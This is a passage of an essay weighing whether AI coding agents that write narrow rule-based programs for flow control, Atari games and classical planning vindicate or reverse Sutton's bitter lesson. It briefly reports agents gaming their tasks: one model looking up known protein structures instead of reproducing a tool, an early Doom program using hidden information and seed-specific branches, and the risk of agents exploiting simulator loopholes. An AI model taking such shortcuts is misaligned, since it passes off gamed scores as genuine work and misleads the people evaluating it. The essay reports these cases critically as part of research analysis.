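# Do AI-engineered specialist systems vindicate or reverse the bitter lesson?

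## What the bitter lesson claims, and why AI-built tools test it

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, in the long run, general methods that can use ever more computation far outperform AI systems that people build from their own knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) drew it from seventy years of AI research. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy putting their own understanding into programs, but by Sutton's account doing so does not lead to lasting progress.

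In 2026, general AI models that owe their abilities to learning on an enormous scale are writing small programs for single jobs and filling them with rules about those jobs. Some of these programs beat neural networks that researchers trained for the same work. They are an awkward case for the bitter lesson because they look like what Sutton told researchers to stop making, yet they are written by models built the way he recommended. Whether they count for or against the lesson depends on which of the claims in Sutton's essay is being tested.

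### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton supports his argument with examples from four fields. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by looking ahead through a vast number of positions. This method is called search, in which a program generates many candidates (here moves, but they can also be plans or whole programs) and keeps those that score best. Many researchers had spent years trying to give chess programs something like a master's understanding. Sutton remembers them as poor losers who complained that brute force was not a general strategy and that people do not play that way.

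Deep Blue fits the lesson less well than this suggests. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, pointed out that the machine combined massive search with extensive expert chess knowledge. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second and scored them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from close study of the game. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file when the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's designers thought that feature was critical in the second game of the match. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, they had decided that the search was good enough, and they spent most of the time before the rematch on the scoring. DeepMind's AlphaZero provided cleaner evidence for Sutton two decades later. It learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence,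 that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware.

Go followed the same course later. For a long time, most people in the field thought that fast search with little knowledge would never challenge an expert at Go, so they put much of their effort into representing human-like knowledge and combining it with local search, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. Programs then began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many sampled continuations of the game. *The grand challenge of computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012) reported that these programs had reached the level of human masters. Sutton gives equal credit to self-play, through which a program learns how good a position is.

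In speech recognition, the contest began in the 1970s, when the US defence research agency DARPA funded several rival systems. Some relied on what people know about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states, with probabilities that a program estimates from recordings. The statistical systems won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy broadly agree, naming statistical learning, supported by computing power and training data, as the main force behind the field's progress.

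The 1976 results are less clear-cut than Sutton's summary, though. The two Carnegie Mellon entries, Hearsay-II and Harpy, attempted the same task with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Hearsay-II ran many cooperating modules, each with its own expertise, and misunderstood 9% of sentences. Harpy misunderstood 5% and needed about a third as much computation per second of speech. Its developers had written a grammar and a set of pronunciations by hand, and a program then spent 13 hours compiling them into one network of 15,000 nodes, which a simple search could match against the sound. Harpy needed little computation at run time (when someone uses a system) because so much of the work happened at build time (when someone makes it). The winning system that year therefore relied on human knowledge, put into a form that suited search. Learning from data replaced most of the handwork only over the following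 decades.

Sutton's last case is computer vision. Early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or hand-designed descriptions of image patches. Sutton says modern networks keep only convolution (applying the same small filter at every place in an image) and a few invariances, and perform much better. But convolution itself builds in knowledge about images. Nielsen similarly said, while warning that this wasn't based on a close reading of recent work, that the best image networks still used image-specific designs and the fully generic ones seemed more like stunts. The case therefore supports building in less knowledge, which is a weaker claim than building in none.

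### Knowledge engineering

The approach that lost in these stories is called knowledge engineering. It means building a system by writing down what is known about a domain as explicit rules, features or procedures. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described the knowledge engineer as someone who works intensively with an expert, draws out what the expert knows, and organises it so that a program can use it. The result is an expert system, which Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, defined as a program that uses substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise to solve problems.

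Feigenbaum's opening example of this work is PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. Its diagnostic knowledge consisted of 55 rules of the form "if these measurements hold, then conclude this". One rule inferred emphysema from a particular combination of airway obstruction, poor gas diffusion and raised lung volumes. No textbook recorded these rules. Engineers extracted them from one lung physiologist with the help of 100 sample cases. They then ran more cases, found gaps and contradictions that sometimes surprised the physiologist, and revised the rules. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the physiologist between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how close a match had to be. The project took less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time.

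The team reused the inference engine from MYCIN, an earlier program for infectious diseases, and replaced its medical rules with their own. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a history of the period, describes this separation of domain rules from a reusable inference engine as a key feature of expert systems. It also reports that companies selling engines without domain knowledge in the 1980s found that customers wanted the knowledge included, because acquiring and representing it was the major cost. Investment reached about $1 billion a year around 1985 and then collapsed, partly because the systems were brittle and expensive to maintain.

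Feigenbaum concluded from this work that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from how general or powerful its inference method is. This seems nearly the opposite of Sutton's principle. Programs, he argued, must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 1977, because general problem-solvers were weak, computers were slow, and PUFF worked.

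### Four claims in one essay

Sutton's argument against this tradition has four parts, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

The bitter lesson's historical claim is that researchers repeatedly built knowledge into their programs, but the breakthroughs came from people who scaled up search and learning.

The cause, according to the economic claim, is that computation gets exponentially cheaper while researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were fixed, adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, the available computation grows enormously, and the added knowledge stops mattering. Huang and colleagues give the usual form of Moore's law, under which the computation available for a given price doubles every 12 to 18 months. Over ten years, that is an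 increase of about 100 to 1,000 times. The argument also depends on expert time not getting cheaper at a similar rate, which Sutton leaves mostly unstated. An hour of a physiologist's time, for example, has not become 100 times cheaper in ten years.

Sutton's structural claim is that building knowledge into a system always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off and the knowledge gets in the way, because it complicates the method and makes it worse at using extra computation. He also argues that the world is endlessly complicated, so any finite set of rules about space, objects or symmetry will leave most of it out. Nielsen quotes an objection from Kyle Cranmer, who works on machine learning in physics, that some problems are close to hopeless for standard deep learning until someone builds in the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the lesson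 applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

In his design rule, Sutton advises people to build in only the methods that can find and capture the world's complexity. He says the search for good approximations should be "by our methods, not by us". He wants agents that can make discoveries, not agents that people have loaded with existing ones.

### A general model writes a narrow program

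*The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, reading and writing files and running commands and tests until it meets a goal or a stopping condition. An agent that writes and maintains a program for one narrow task is a builder, and the program, which can do only that task, is a specialist system. The builder needs an evaluator, an automatic test or score for comparing candidate programs.

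Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, set up this arrangement for a family of engineering problems in which a controller must calm or steer a moving fluid with small jets, heaters or other devices. The standard modern tool is deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Garnier and colleagues kept the simulators, sensors, permitted actions and rewards, and asked a coding agent to write the controller as readable code. In their notation each round of the search is

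$$c_{k+1} = A(c_k, \tau_k, J(c_k), \mathcal{L}_k).$$

Here $c_k$ is the current program, $\tau_k$ the record of what happened when it ran, $J(c_k)$ the program's score, and $\mathcal{L}_k$ a ledger of everything tried so far, including failed ideas. $A$ is the builder and $J$ the evaluator. The agent reads the ledger, proposes new controllers, runs them in the simulator, and revises their constants or structure. It then removes unnecessary branches and tests what remains on conditions it has not tried.

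The agent could not look inside the simulator, copy it to peek ahead, or alter the reward. It had the same number of simulation steps as the learning algorithms, including any steps used in runs it abandoned early. The best written controller outscored the best learned one on 8 of 13 tasks, tied on 2 and lost on 3. In one simulated turbulent channel, the code cut drag by nearly 40%, against about 30% for the strongest learned controller. Model use cost about $12 per task with the main agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its Codex tool.

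What the agent wrote is recognisably domain knowledge. One task concerns a thin film of liquid running down a surface, with five jets to suppress the waves. For each jet $j$ the controller takes a short window of flow readings from upstream and computes four numbers: the average deviation from normal flow ($\mu_j$), the slope ($s_j$), the curvature ($\kappa_j$) and the last reading's deviation ($\ell_j$). It combines them into a description of the wave's shape,

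$$\sigma_j = \mu_j - 0.585\,s_j + 0.922\,\kappa_j - 0.228\,\ell_j,$$

waits eleven time steps, and pushes against that shape:

$$\tilde a_{j,t} = \mathrm{clip}\left(-0.348\,\sigma_{j,t-11}\,0.95^{\,j} + 0.026,\ -1,\ 1\right).$$

The clip keeps the command within the jet's limits. The program ignores very small commands, then blends 16% of the new command with 84% of the last one so that the jets do not jerk. The delay accounts for the time a wave takes to travel from the sensor to the jet. An engineer who knew the problem well might write something similar, and the program resembles the expert systems that Feigenbaum championed.

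It is also narrow. When Garnier and colleagues applied a controller for flow around a cylinder, unchanged, to a faster flow regime, its score fell to −0.618. Limited further search raised the score to 0.243.

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a similar process with the Atari game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. At 387 points, the agent's program returned the ball reliably but kept sending it around the same path. The agent examined a video and the log, then added a rule that shifts the aiming point when no brick has fallen for a while. That raised the score to 507. A rule for fast low balls then raised it to 839, and late-game adjustments to 864, the maximum.

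Both experiments required readable code, however. Garnier and colleagues disqualified any controller that trained or loaded a neural network, and they note that the agents could have written one. Weng also told the agent not to train a network. So neither result shows that an agent would choose rules over a network if allowed either. A specialist system can also be a small trained model. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, matched the published performance of one tool and scored 112.5% on another. On the most complex tool, performance dropped sharply for every agent except GPT-5.6 Sol, which had looked up known protein structures instead of reproducing the tool.

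### Where the new case presses on the argument

AI-built tools challenge the economic claim most. Sutton's cost argument assumes that only people write domain knowledge. If the price of computation halves every 18 months and wages stay constant, a method that relies on computation can buy about 100 times as much of it for the same money after ten years, while a method that relies on experts can buy no more of their hours. But if a model writes the domain knowledge, that work is also bought with computation, so both methods benefit equally from falling prices. The better method is then the one that gets more performance from each unit of computation, which Moore's law does not determine.

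PUFF used almost 50 hours of a specialist's time, plus weeks of work by engineers, while each flow controller used $12 of model time. This comparison is rough and understates what the controllers required, since the $12 leaves out the cost of training GPT-5.5, running the simulators, and paying the people who wrote the simulators and rewards. Equal simulation budgets don't correct for this, because they count simulator steps but not the language model's computation. Even so, the work that knowledge engineers found most expensive is now among the cheapest parts of the job.

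The design rule doesn't make clear whether an AI builder counts as one of "our methods" or as closer to "us". If it is one of our methods, the film controller is a model case of Sutton's advice, because people supplied a general learner, a score and a search, and the search found the eleven-step delay. If the builder is closer to "us", because it learned from what people wrote about fluids and control, then the controller is human knowledge passed on indirectly. It is also unclear whether the rule applies to the controller alone or to the builder and controller together. Sutton objects to agents that contain finished discoveries. The controller alone contains little else and discovers nothing, but the two together make discoveries and save them in a file.

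The historical and structural claims feel less pressure for now. Both concern the long run, and the flow-control results date from July 2026.

### Two readings

On the return reading, AI-built specialist systems reverse the bitter lesson by bringing back knowledge engineering. Explicit rules could always do more than their record suggested, but they lost because people didn't have the labour to write and maintain enough of them. Weng comes close to this position, calling expert systems the ancestors of the Breakout program and comparing their maintenance by hand to spinning thread before the Industrial Revolution. On this reading, now that AI can supply the labour, the best system for a job is once again one full of knowledge about that job.

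On the compiled-output reading, AI-built specialist systems do not reverse the bitter lesson. A compiler translates a program into a form that runs fast, but the programmer still gets credit for the work. In the same way, a specialist system is a stored product of a general learner, which remains the real method. The specialist takes little compute to run, and the learner can replace it at any time. On this reading, researchers who want better specialists should improve the general model and give it more search, as Sutton would have advised.

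The current flow-control results fit both readings, so choosing between them requires evidence that would differ depending on which reading is right.

### What would vindicate the lesson, and what would reverse it

Sutton grants that built-in knowledge wins early, so a win for explicit code in 2026 would not refute his historical claim. A repeat of what happened in Go would vindicate the lesson. Written controllers would lead for some years, and then a learned controller, or a general model acting directly, would overtake them once somebody used enough computation. The lesson would be reversed if AI-written code stayed ahead in a field where people kept spending heavily on learned systems. Either verdict needs a deadline. Nielsen complained that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100, and a prediction with no deadline can't be proven wrong. Either verdict also depends on which systems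 count as AI. People have always written operating systems and calculators by hand, and Nielsen counts these against the lesson, while a defender can answer that they were never AI. A defender who wants to classify flow controllers as ordinary software should do so before seeing which approach wins.

Either outcome would be evidence mainly about tasks with easily measured goals. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, observed that all four of Sutton's fields have such goals. For example, a game has a winner, and a transcript is right or wrong. The builders' successes are also in areas where results are easy to measure, because the builders need an evaluator to guide their search. Most office work is harder to measure, so both the old record and the new results provide little evidence about it.

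The economic claim would be vindicated if the total cost of a specialist system of a given quality fell with the price of computation and included few hours of human work. If people's time remains the main expense, for example in writing evaluators or checking that a controller is safe to install, then cheap computation is not driving the result and the claim fails for these systems. Vindication would also weaken Sutton's economic reason for avoiding rules, because computation would have made them cheaper to write.

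The structural claim predicts that written programs will plateau. It gains support if they improve quickly and then stall while learned systems keep improving on the same growing budget, or if old rules pile up until they block new ones. It loses support if programs keep improving as builders get more search and better models, and if builders discard old rules without trouble. The early evidence is mixed. Garnier and colleagues gave one controller a much richer view of the flow around a cylinder, and it did worse than the version with a few sensors (−0.333 against −0.124, where the best learned controller scored about zero). The extra information seems only to have enlarged the space the agent had to search, which is roughly what Sutton would expect. Weng cannot imagine pure code, with no network, solving ImageNet, the standard test of recognising objects in photographs. *Can Coding Agents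 Be General Agents?* (2026) agrees with Sutton on a related question, arguing that domain-specific tools and guardrails around agents fix one failure at a time and that general methods will probably win in the end. On the other hand, when Garnier and colleagues held the prompts and simulation budget fixed on seven tasks and changed only the agent, average scores ran from 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.13 for GPT-5.5. All the agents were equally restricted to readable code, so the limit on those tasks lay at least partly in the builder.

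Whether the design rule holds depends on where a program's useful content comes from. If the builder finds it by search against the evaluator, and would still find it without having read human work on the subject, the builder counts as "our methods" and the rule stands. If the content is mostly recall, and performance collapses without the human sources, the program relies on people's discoveries, which supports the return reading. Breakout's loop-breaking rule looks like something the agent found, since it added the rule after examining a failure, but nudging a stuck process is an old trick that the model had surely met. *ReproBAIT* faced the same doubt, because public code for two of its tools may well have been in the models' training data. It used another language model to scan the agents' transcripts for signs of prior knowledge, and measured how much of the agents' code matched the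 original line for line. Such checks can catch copying, but they are much less good at catching a general idea that the model picked up from a textbook and put into its own code.

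## The case for a return to knowledge engineering

The return reading rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Rule-based systems failed mainly because people could not afford to write and maintain them.
2. Coding agents remove most of that cost.
3. What the agents write is explicit knowledge about the domain.
4. On some tasks, the written program matches or beats a trained neural network.

If all four are true, knowledge engineering should return.

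*Learning Beyond Gradients* makes this case most fully, though Weng came to it by accident. Weng maintains EnvPool, a library that runs game environments for AI research, and wanted to check that the games still behaved correctly. Running a neural network for every check took too much compute, so Weng asked OpenAI's Codex, then using GPT-5.4, for simple rules that would play better than chance. Some of the rules ended up playing about as well as networks. In what Weng calls heuristic learning, a coding agent improves a program by editing it, while the weights of the underlying model stay fixed. The agent maintains the code that plays the game, the code that reads the game's state, the tests, the replays, and a record of what it has already tried.

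### Premise 1: rules cost too much to maintain

Weng's account of the old rule systems will be familiar to anyone who has maintained a large program. Somebody adds a rule to fix one case, and the next day a different case breaks. They add an exception, and before long nobody dares to delete anything. The first rule is easy to write, but keeping each new rule consistent with all the earlier ones is hard. On this account, many of the rules that people abandoned were good enough but took too much work to maintain.

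The high cost of expert systems partly supports this premise. But those systems were also brittle, and cheap labour fixes that only if somebody can work out which rule is missing. Go supports the premise less. The weakness of the knowledge-based programs suggests that their programmers could not say what a strong player sees, however many hours they had. Weng's doubt that pure code could solve ImageNet points to the same obstacle, since the limit there is what code can express.

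A programmer can write down and test the rules for driving a train, because it runs on a track and obeys signals. The rules for driving a car would never be finished. A person learns what a traffic cone is by seeing cones, but a programmer would have to write a rule for cones and then more rules for the other things found on streets. Neither case gives much support to the argument for a return to knowledge engineering, because people could already afford to write the train's rules, and cheaper labour would not complete the car's. The argument depends on tasks in between, where rules would work but are too numerous or too entangled for people to maintain at a reasonable price.

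### Premise 2: coding agents remove most of the cost

Weng first asked Codex, in one line, for a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. It was impossible to tell from the low score whether the agent had misread the controls, misjudged where the ball was, or chosen a bad strategy. Weng then asked for a cycle of work in which the agent had to try out the controls, write code to detect the state of the game, write a policy (the part of the program that picks actions), play full games, log each trial, make videos and look for the cause of each failure. The agent then edited and simplified the program and checked that it could still do what it had done before.

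This cycle raised the Breakout program's score from 387 to 864. The agent first compared the screen with the game's 128 bytes of memory and worked out which bytes held the positions of the ball and the paddle. Its first program scored 99, and the agent needed about 43,000 steps of play to reach 387, where the ball got stuck in a loop. Weng suspects that a person would have kept tuning how accurately the program returned the ball. The agent instead added a rule to break the loop. After 1,024 steps without a reward, the program aims off-centre by 12 pixels one way, then 12 the other way, then 6 each way.

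The rule for fast, low balls corrected an overshoot. The program had been steering for a point six steps ahead of the ball, and the paddle drifted past it, so the agent cut the lead to three steps. To gain the last 25 points, from 839 to 864, the agent tried dead zones, different serves and a bias towards the side with more bricks, but many of these changes did nothing. It finally succeeded by adding a condition for the late game. Once the program has cleared the first wall of bricks, at 432 points, it fades out the deliberate aiming error as the ball comes within eight steps of the paddle. It also allows for two pixels of paddle drift. The new version reached the maximum score in all three games it played.

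The agent later replaced the memory reader with one that finds the ball and paddle by colour in the image, and the program's score went from 310 back to 864 within 14,504 steps. Weng warns that this doesn't mean the agent learned the game from images in 14,504 steps, because the geometry and the loop-breaking rule already existed. But it does show that maintenance took little work because the agent could change one part and leave most of the rest alone.

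Weng thinks the maintenance burden remains. The essay introduces the term "coupling complexity" for the number of states, rules, tests and past constraints that an edit must account for. An 80-line program in which every line affects every other can be harder to maintain than a 500-line program with clean parts and good tests. Stronger models can handle more coupling, and good logs and tests help. Still, a program that only gains rules will eventually become too complex for its agent to maintain, so Weng wants agents to fold old patches into simpler code as they go.

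In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the method against people. They took 12 games from Tsinghua University's annual programming contest, in which people write programs to play a newly invented game, and used 1,920 of the contestants' programs as opponents. They then had seven combinations of a model and a harness write programs for the same games. A harness is the code around a model that feeds it information, checks its actions and organises its steps. Each combination could play 128 small matches against opponents of its choice and request 16 evaluations against the whole field.

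Claude Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, took first place in six of the twelve games. No agent came first in the other six, though the best result was second place in one of them and fifth in two more. Yang and colleagues link the failures to the length of the rules. Agents came first in five of the six games with shorter rules but only one of the six with longer rules, as Weng's idea of coupling would suggest. However, the games in which no agent came first also had about twice as many opponents on average (213 against 107), which makes first place harder to take, so rule length may not be the whole explanation.

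The records of one model, GLM-5.3, look a lot like ordinary software maintenance. It reached first place in four games, improved with some setbacks in five, and got stuck in three after early progress. In Dorado, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes, it climbed from 41st place to 2nd. First it stopped sending several heroes to the same mine, where their yields don't add up. Then it concentrated its upgrades on two heroes, which took it from 14th to 3rd. Trying a four-hero line-up and unconditional use of a sacrifice ability dropped it to 46th and 43rd, so it went back to its best saved version. An agent can recover from mistakes like these if a score reveals them, because undoing them takes almost no effort.

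Even with agents, somebody has to build the simulator and evaluator that provide that score, and check that the program wins without cheating. Early versions of Weng's program for the shooting game Doom used the map, hidden information about objects, and special branches for particular random seeds, but the final version uses none of these. Garnier and colleagues warn that without strict limits, an agent may exploit loopholes in a simulator instead of finding a real control strategy. Most of this apparatus already exists for games, but building it for a new industrial task might take more work than writing the rules did.

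### Premise 3: agents write explicit domain knowledge

The film controller with its eleven-step delay supports this premise, and so does the controller for the simulated turbulent channel. It reads the flow at many points on both walls. At each point $i$, it takes the velocity along the wall and the velocity at right angles to it, and rescales both against that wall's average to get $\hat u_i$ and $\hat v_i$. It then computes

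$$s_i = -0.264\,\hat v_i + 0.211\,\hat u_i,$$

smooths the result over neighbouring points, subtracts the wall's mean, and limits the command to between −0.30 and 0.30. Garnier and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. Without the rescaling, the score collapsed to between 0.02 and 0.05. Without the $\hat u$ term, it fell to between 0.10 and 0.16. An engineer can learn something from this, namely that the controller has to respond to how the flow at a point differs from the rest of the wall, and that its absolute speed is a poor guide.

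Other controllers in the same study are explicit but contain much less knowledge. The one for mixing a fluid alternates between two wall motions, applying each for 42 steps, without using any measurements of the fluid. The one for a vibrating body follows a fixed schedule interpolated from 18 stored numbers. The one for the cylinder's jets depends on a list of weights that Garnier and colleagues label a "learned vector". These numbers are easy to read but explain very little.

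Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a long series of well-timed moves to get anywhere, is the extreme case. One of Weng's runs scored 400 points by playing 86 macro-actions (short fixed sequences of moves) in order over 1,769 steps, without reacting to what happened in the game. In a separate attempt, the agent searched through a graph of game states and cut the distance to the key from 72 to 28, but never scored a point. Weng concludes that ordinary if-then code is the wrong form for such a game, because the program needs ways to recover from a slip and rejoin its plan. The script from the 400-point run is explicit, but a knowledge engineer would hardly call it knowledge of the game, because it only records one success.

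A transfer test in the flow-control study helps to separate knowledge from fitted numbers. When Garnier and colleagues moved the film controller from five jets to ten, the agent kept the four measurements of the wave's shape, the delay and the smoothing, and changed only the constants in them. The delay went from 11 steps to 8. The factor that scales the command from one jet to the next went from 0.95 to 1.03, so the push now grows at each successive jet instead of shrinking, which makes it hard to see the factor as a fact about liquid films. The structure carried over because it captures something about waves that travel downstream, while the constants look more like the weights of a very small trained model.

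Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, supplied the knowledge more directly. They gave GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, the source code of each environment, which specifies how every action changes the state and what earns a reward. The agent worked out decision rules from the code and turned them into a program. On some tasks the program worked without any trial play, and comparisons with agents that could not see the source confirmed that reading it helped. This is close to what a knowledge engineer did with an expert, with source code in the expert's place. But it requires someone to have already written the environment's rules as code, which people have done for games and simulators but not for a real street.

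### Premise 4: the programs match or beat trained networks

Breakout could have been a lucky choice, so Weng ran the same instructions on 57 Atari games. Each game had three runs with the screen as input and three with the game's memory, for a total of 342. The agents received no hints during the runs and could not read the games' source code.

Weng reports scores on a scale where 1 matches a human reference player. After about a million steps of play, the agents' rule-based programs had median scores across games of 0.32 with screen input and 0.26 with memory input, clearly ahead of PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, at the same point. After 9.7 million steps, the programs had reached 0.81 and 0.59, while two versions of PPO had 0.88 and 0.92 at 10 million. The rules led early and the networks overtook them, which is Sutton's pattern on a very small scale. Weng also gives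 a median of 1.18 for the best single run in each game, but this overstates the agents' performance because it picks the best of six attempts. The rules did relatively well on Asterix, Bowling and Tennis, and PPO was far stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner. All these comparisons count steps of play and leave out the computation that the agents used to read logs and write code.

Weng's other headline result is for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. The agent started with a rhythm, in which left and right legs swing in opposite phase and a simple controller pulls each joint towards its place in the cycle. That scored about 2,292. Corrections for heading and a finer rhythm brought it to 3,162, and a broad search over the settings did not reliably improve on that. The agent then tried something else. At every step $t$, the program still computes the rhythmic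 action $g_t$, but it also tries out dozens of sequences of small corrections inside a local copy of the physics simulator. It picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome and applies its first correction $r_t$:

$$a_t = \mathrm{clip}(g_t + r_t,\ -1,\ 1).$$

With this planning and more tuning, Ant scored 6,146 in its best game and averaged 6,006 over five. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, averaged 11,836.7 over five games with the same mixture of gait rules and planning. Both results are in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning.

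The rules alone stalled at about half of Ant's final score, and nearly all the later progress came after the agent added planning, which is search in Sutton's sense. One version compares 48 sequences of 8 steps each, or 384 simulated steps for every real one. Weng's log omits the simulated steps, since a test of five 1,000-step games adds only 5,000 steps to the total. A trained policy network normally chooses actions without simulating them first, so the two are not being compared on equal terms. Ant is better evidence for combining knowledge with search, as Deep Blue did, than for rules alone.

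The flow-control results, with 10 wins or ties in 13 tasks, are fairer evidence because the agents there could not use this kind of look-ahead. Some of the written controllers were also more robust than the learned ones, which were trained with PPO and two other algorithms, SAC and TD3. When Garnier and colleagues ran the controllers for the cylinder's jets for 400 steps instead of the original 80, the PPO network began to lose stability soon after step 80. The written controller and the SAC network remained stable, though the written one had scored slightly below the best network over the original 80 steps. On a heat-convection task, when they cut the sensor readings from 192 to 48, the written controllers did about as well as before, while the TD3 network got steadily worse. With only 12 readings, both did worse. These robustness results are the best evidence for premise 4, and they come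 from a field where a few well-chosen measurements contain most of the useful information.

Other groups have found similar results in other settings. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had already used language models to refine Python programs for Atari games, and reported scores competitive with deep reinforcement learning. The programs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which ranged from team combat to grid puzzles, matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning after much less experience. Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, had agents write one reusable program for each of 28 simulated robot environments, where a robot must decide both what to do and how to move. But those programs receive a complete description of the objects around them, so the study did not test perception, where hand-built rules did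 worst in the past.

Weng's Doom program is a partial exception. It finds monsters and supplies on the screen by colour and shape, and it averaged 557 points over ten games on one of the harder maps. Colour thresholds evidently work on the graphics of an old shooting game, which are far simpler than photographs.

### Planning programs and the search around them

Classical planning offers a cleaner test of whether success comes from rules or from search. In these problems, a program is given the starting state, the goal and the exact effect of every action, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, for example, it must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Most planners use a heuristic, a function $h$ that estimates how far a state $s$ is from the goal. Greedy best-first search keeps a list of the states it has found and always explores the one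 with the lowest $h(s)$ next. Premise 1 looks right here, because general heuristics work in any domain but are less accurate than heuristics for a single domain, which take experts a lot of effort to write.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write Python heuristics, each for a single planning domain. They sent the same prompt 25 times for each domain and kept the heuristic that solved the most training problems. The test problems were far larger, with up to 488 blocks in Blocksworld against at most 29 in training. DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 test problems, despite running in a slow Python planner. The strongest learned heuristic solved 371, and six general heuristics designed by people solved between 294 and 324, all running in a fast C++ planner. The experiments cost about $7 in total.

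Two of the eight domains, Blocksworld and Spanner, account for the DeepSeek heuristics' whole lead over the general heuristics. On the other six, the DeepSeek heuristics solved 237 problems and the best general heuristic solved 254, though the slower planner may explain some of that gap. The learned heuristic applies Gaussian process regression, an older statistical method, to features of each problem instead of using a neural network. So the result shows that written code matched machine learning, which is slightly weaker than premise 4.

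The search algorithm guarantees that every plan is correct, and the heuristic affects only how quickly the search finds one. A defender of the bitter lesson can fairly call this a general search method guided by some knowledge. But two other studies got good results with much less search.

Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, asked language models for policies that choose each action directly. Without search, the policies solved 563 of 900 test problems, compared with 557 for LAMA, a leading general planner, and 502 for a learned heuristic. They solved all 90 problems in each of six domains but none in two others, Sokoban and Floortile. Letting the system fall back on search in domains where the policy had done badly in training raised the total to 630. The policies' plans could be very inefficient. On some delivery problems they were up to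 100 times worse than LAMA's, and the policies sometimes picked random actions that undid earlier ones.

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, kept heuristics but aimed for ones so reliable that a planner could simply walk downhill, moving each time to a neighbouring state with a lower value and never backing up. This works if every state $s$ that the planner can reach by such steps, short of the goal, has a neighbour $s'$ with

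$$h(s') < h(s).$$

A checker tests each new heuristic on the training problems. If a state breaks the condition, the checker returns that state and the values of its neighbouring states to the language model.

One Blocksworld repair shows how specific this feedback is. Two blocks each sat on the block where the other had to go. The model's first heuristic gave this state a value of 4 but gave 5 to the state after either possible first move, because it detected the mutual blocking only once the arm had lifted a block. A planner that moves only to states with lower values would have stopped before its first move. The repaired heuristic detects the blocking at the start and gives that state a value of 6, so lifting a block now lowers the value.

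With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method needed 3.4 attempts per domain on average instead of 25, and the downhill walk solved about 623 of 900 test problems. The earlier method, with the same model and full best-first search, solved 573. A standard general heuristic called FF solved 298 with that search, and only 30 by walking downhill. In 2,700 test runs, the planner got stuck just once, and its other failures were all cases where it ran out of time. When Pereira and colleagues replaced the counterexamples with a report of which problem the heuristic had failed to solve, the number solved by walking downhill fell to 412. (Totals from different studies aren't comparable, because the planners and time limits differ. FF solved 430 of the same 900 problems in Chen and colleagues' tests.)

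These results weaken the objection that general search is mainly responsible for the performance, but they don't remove it, because the checker itself searches through the training problems for states that break the condition. The new method moves most of the search from run time to build time and produces a program full of explicit facts about blocks. Some domains are still hard. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, the downhill walk solved 30 of 90 problems, about as many as the older heuristics did.

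### What survives of the four premises

Premise 2 has the strongest support. Agents now cheaply do the patching, testing and undoing that used to exhaust people, as long as an automatic score shows when they have broken something. Without such a score, human checking may still be the main cost of rules.

Premise 1 is true of a smaller class of systems than the argument assumes. A shortage of labour probably limited progress on planning heuristics and many simple games. Progress on Go and computer vision required knowledge that nobody could put into words, so cheaper programmers would not have helped. Premise 3 holds for the structure of the better programs, such as the delay in the film controller or the blocking rule in Blocksworld, but it fails for fixed scripts and is doubtful for finely tuned constants. The flow controllers give premise 4 solid support, but nearly all the evidence for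 it comes from simulators, where a modest set of numbers can represent the important facts. The programs are also usually compared with a standard learning algorithm that has a limited budget.

Together, the premises support a return to knowledge engineering for tasks that people can simulate, score and describe compactly, including some where neural networks were the obvious choice a year or two ago. They don't support the general reversal of the bitter lesson that the case for a return needs, and even Weng doesn't argue for one. For robots, Weng proposes small neural networks for perception and rules for new data and safety limits. A language model would keep improving the rules and then train on the data the rules produce.

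## The case for treating specialist systems as compiled output

Every win for AI-written rules is compatible with the compiled-output reading, under which the bitter lesson stands. The reading's comparison with a compiler must be defined exactly before anyone can test it, because programmers have several ways of turning something general and slow into something narrow and fast.

### Partial evaluation, distillation and caching

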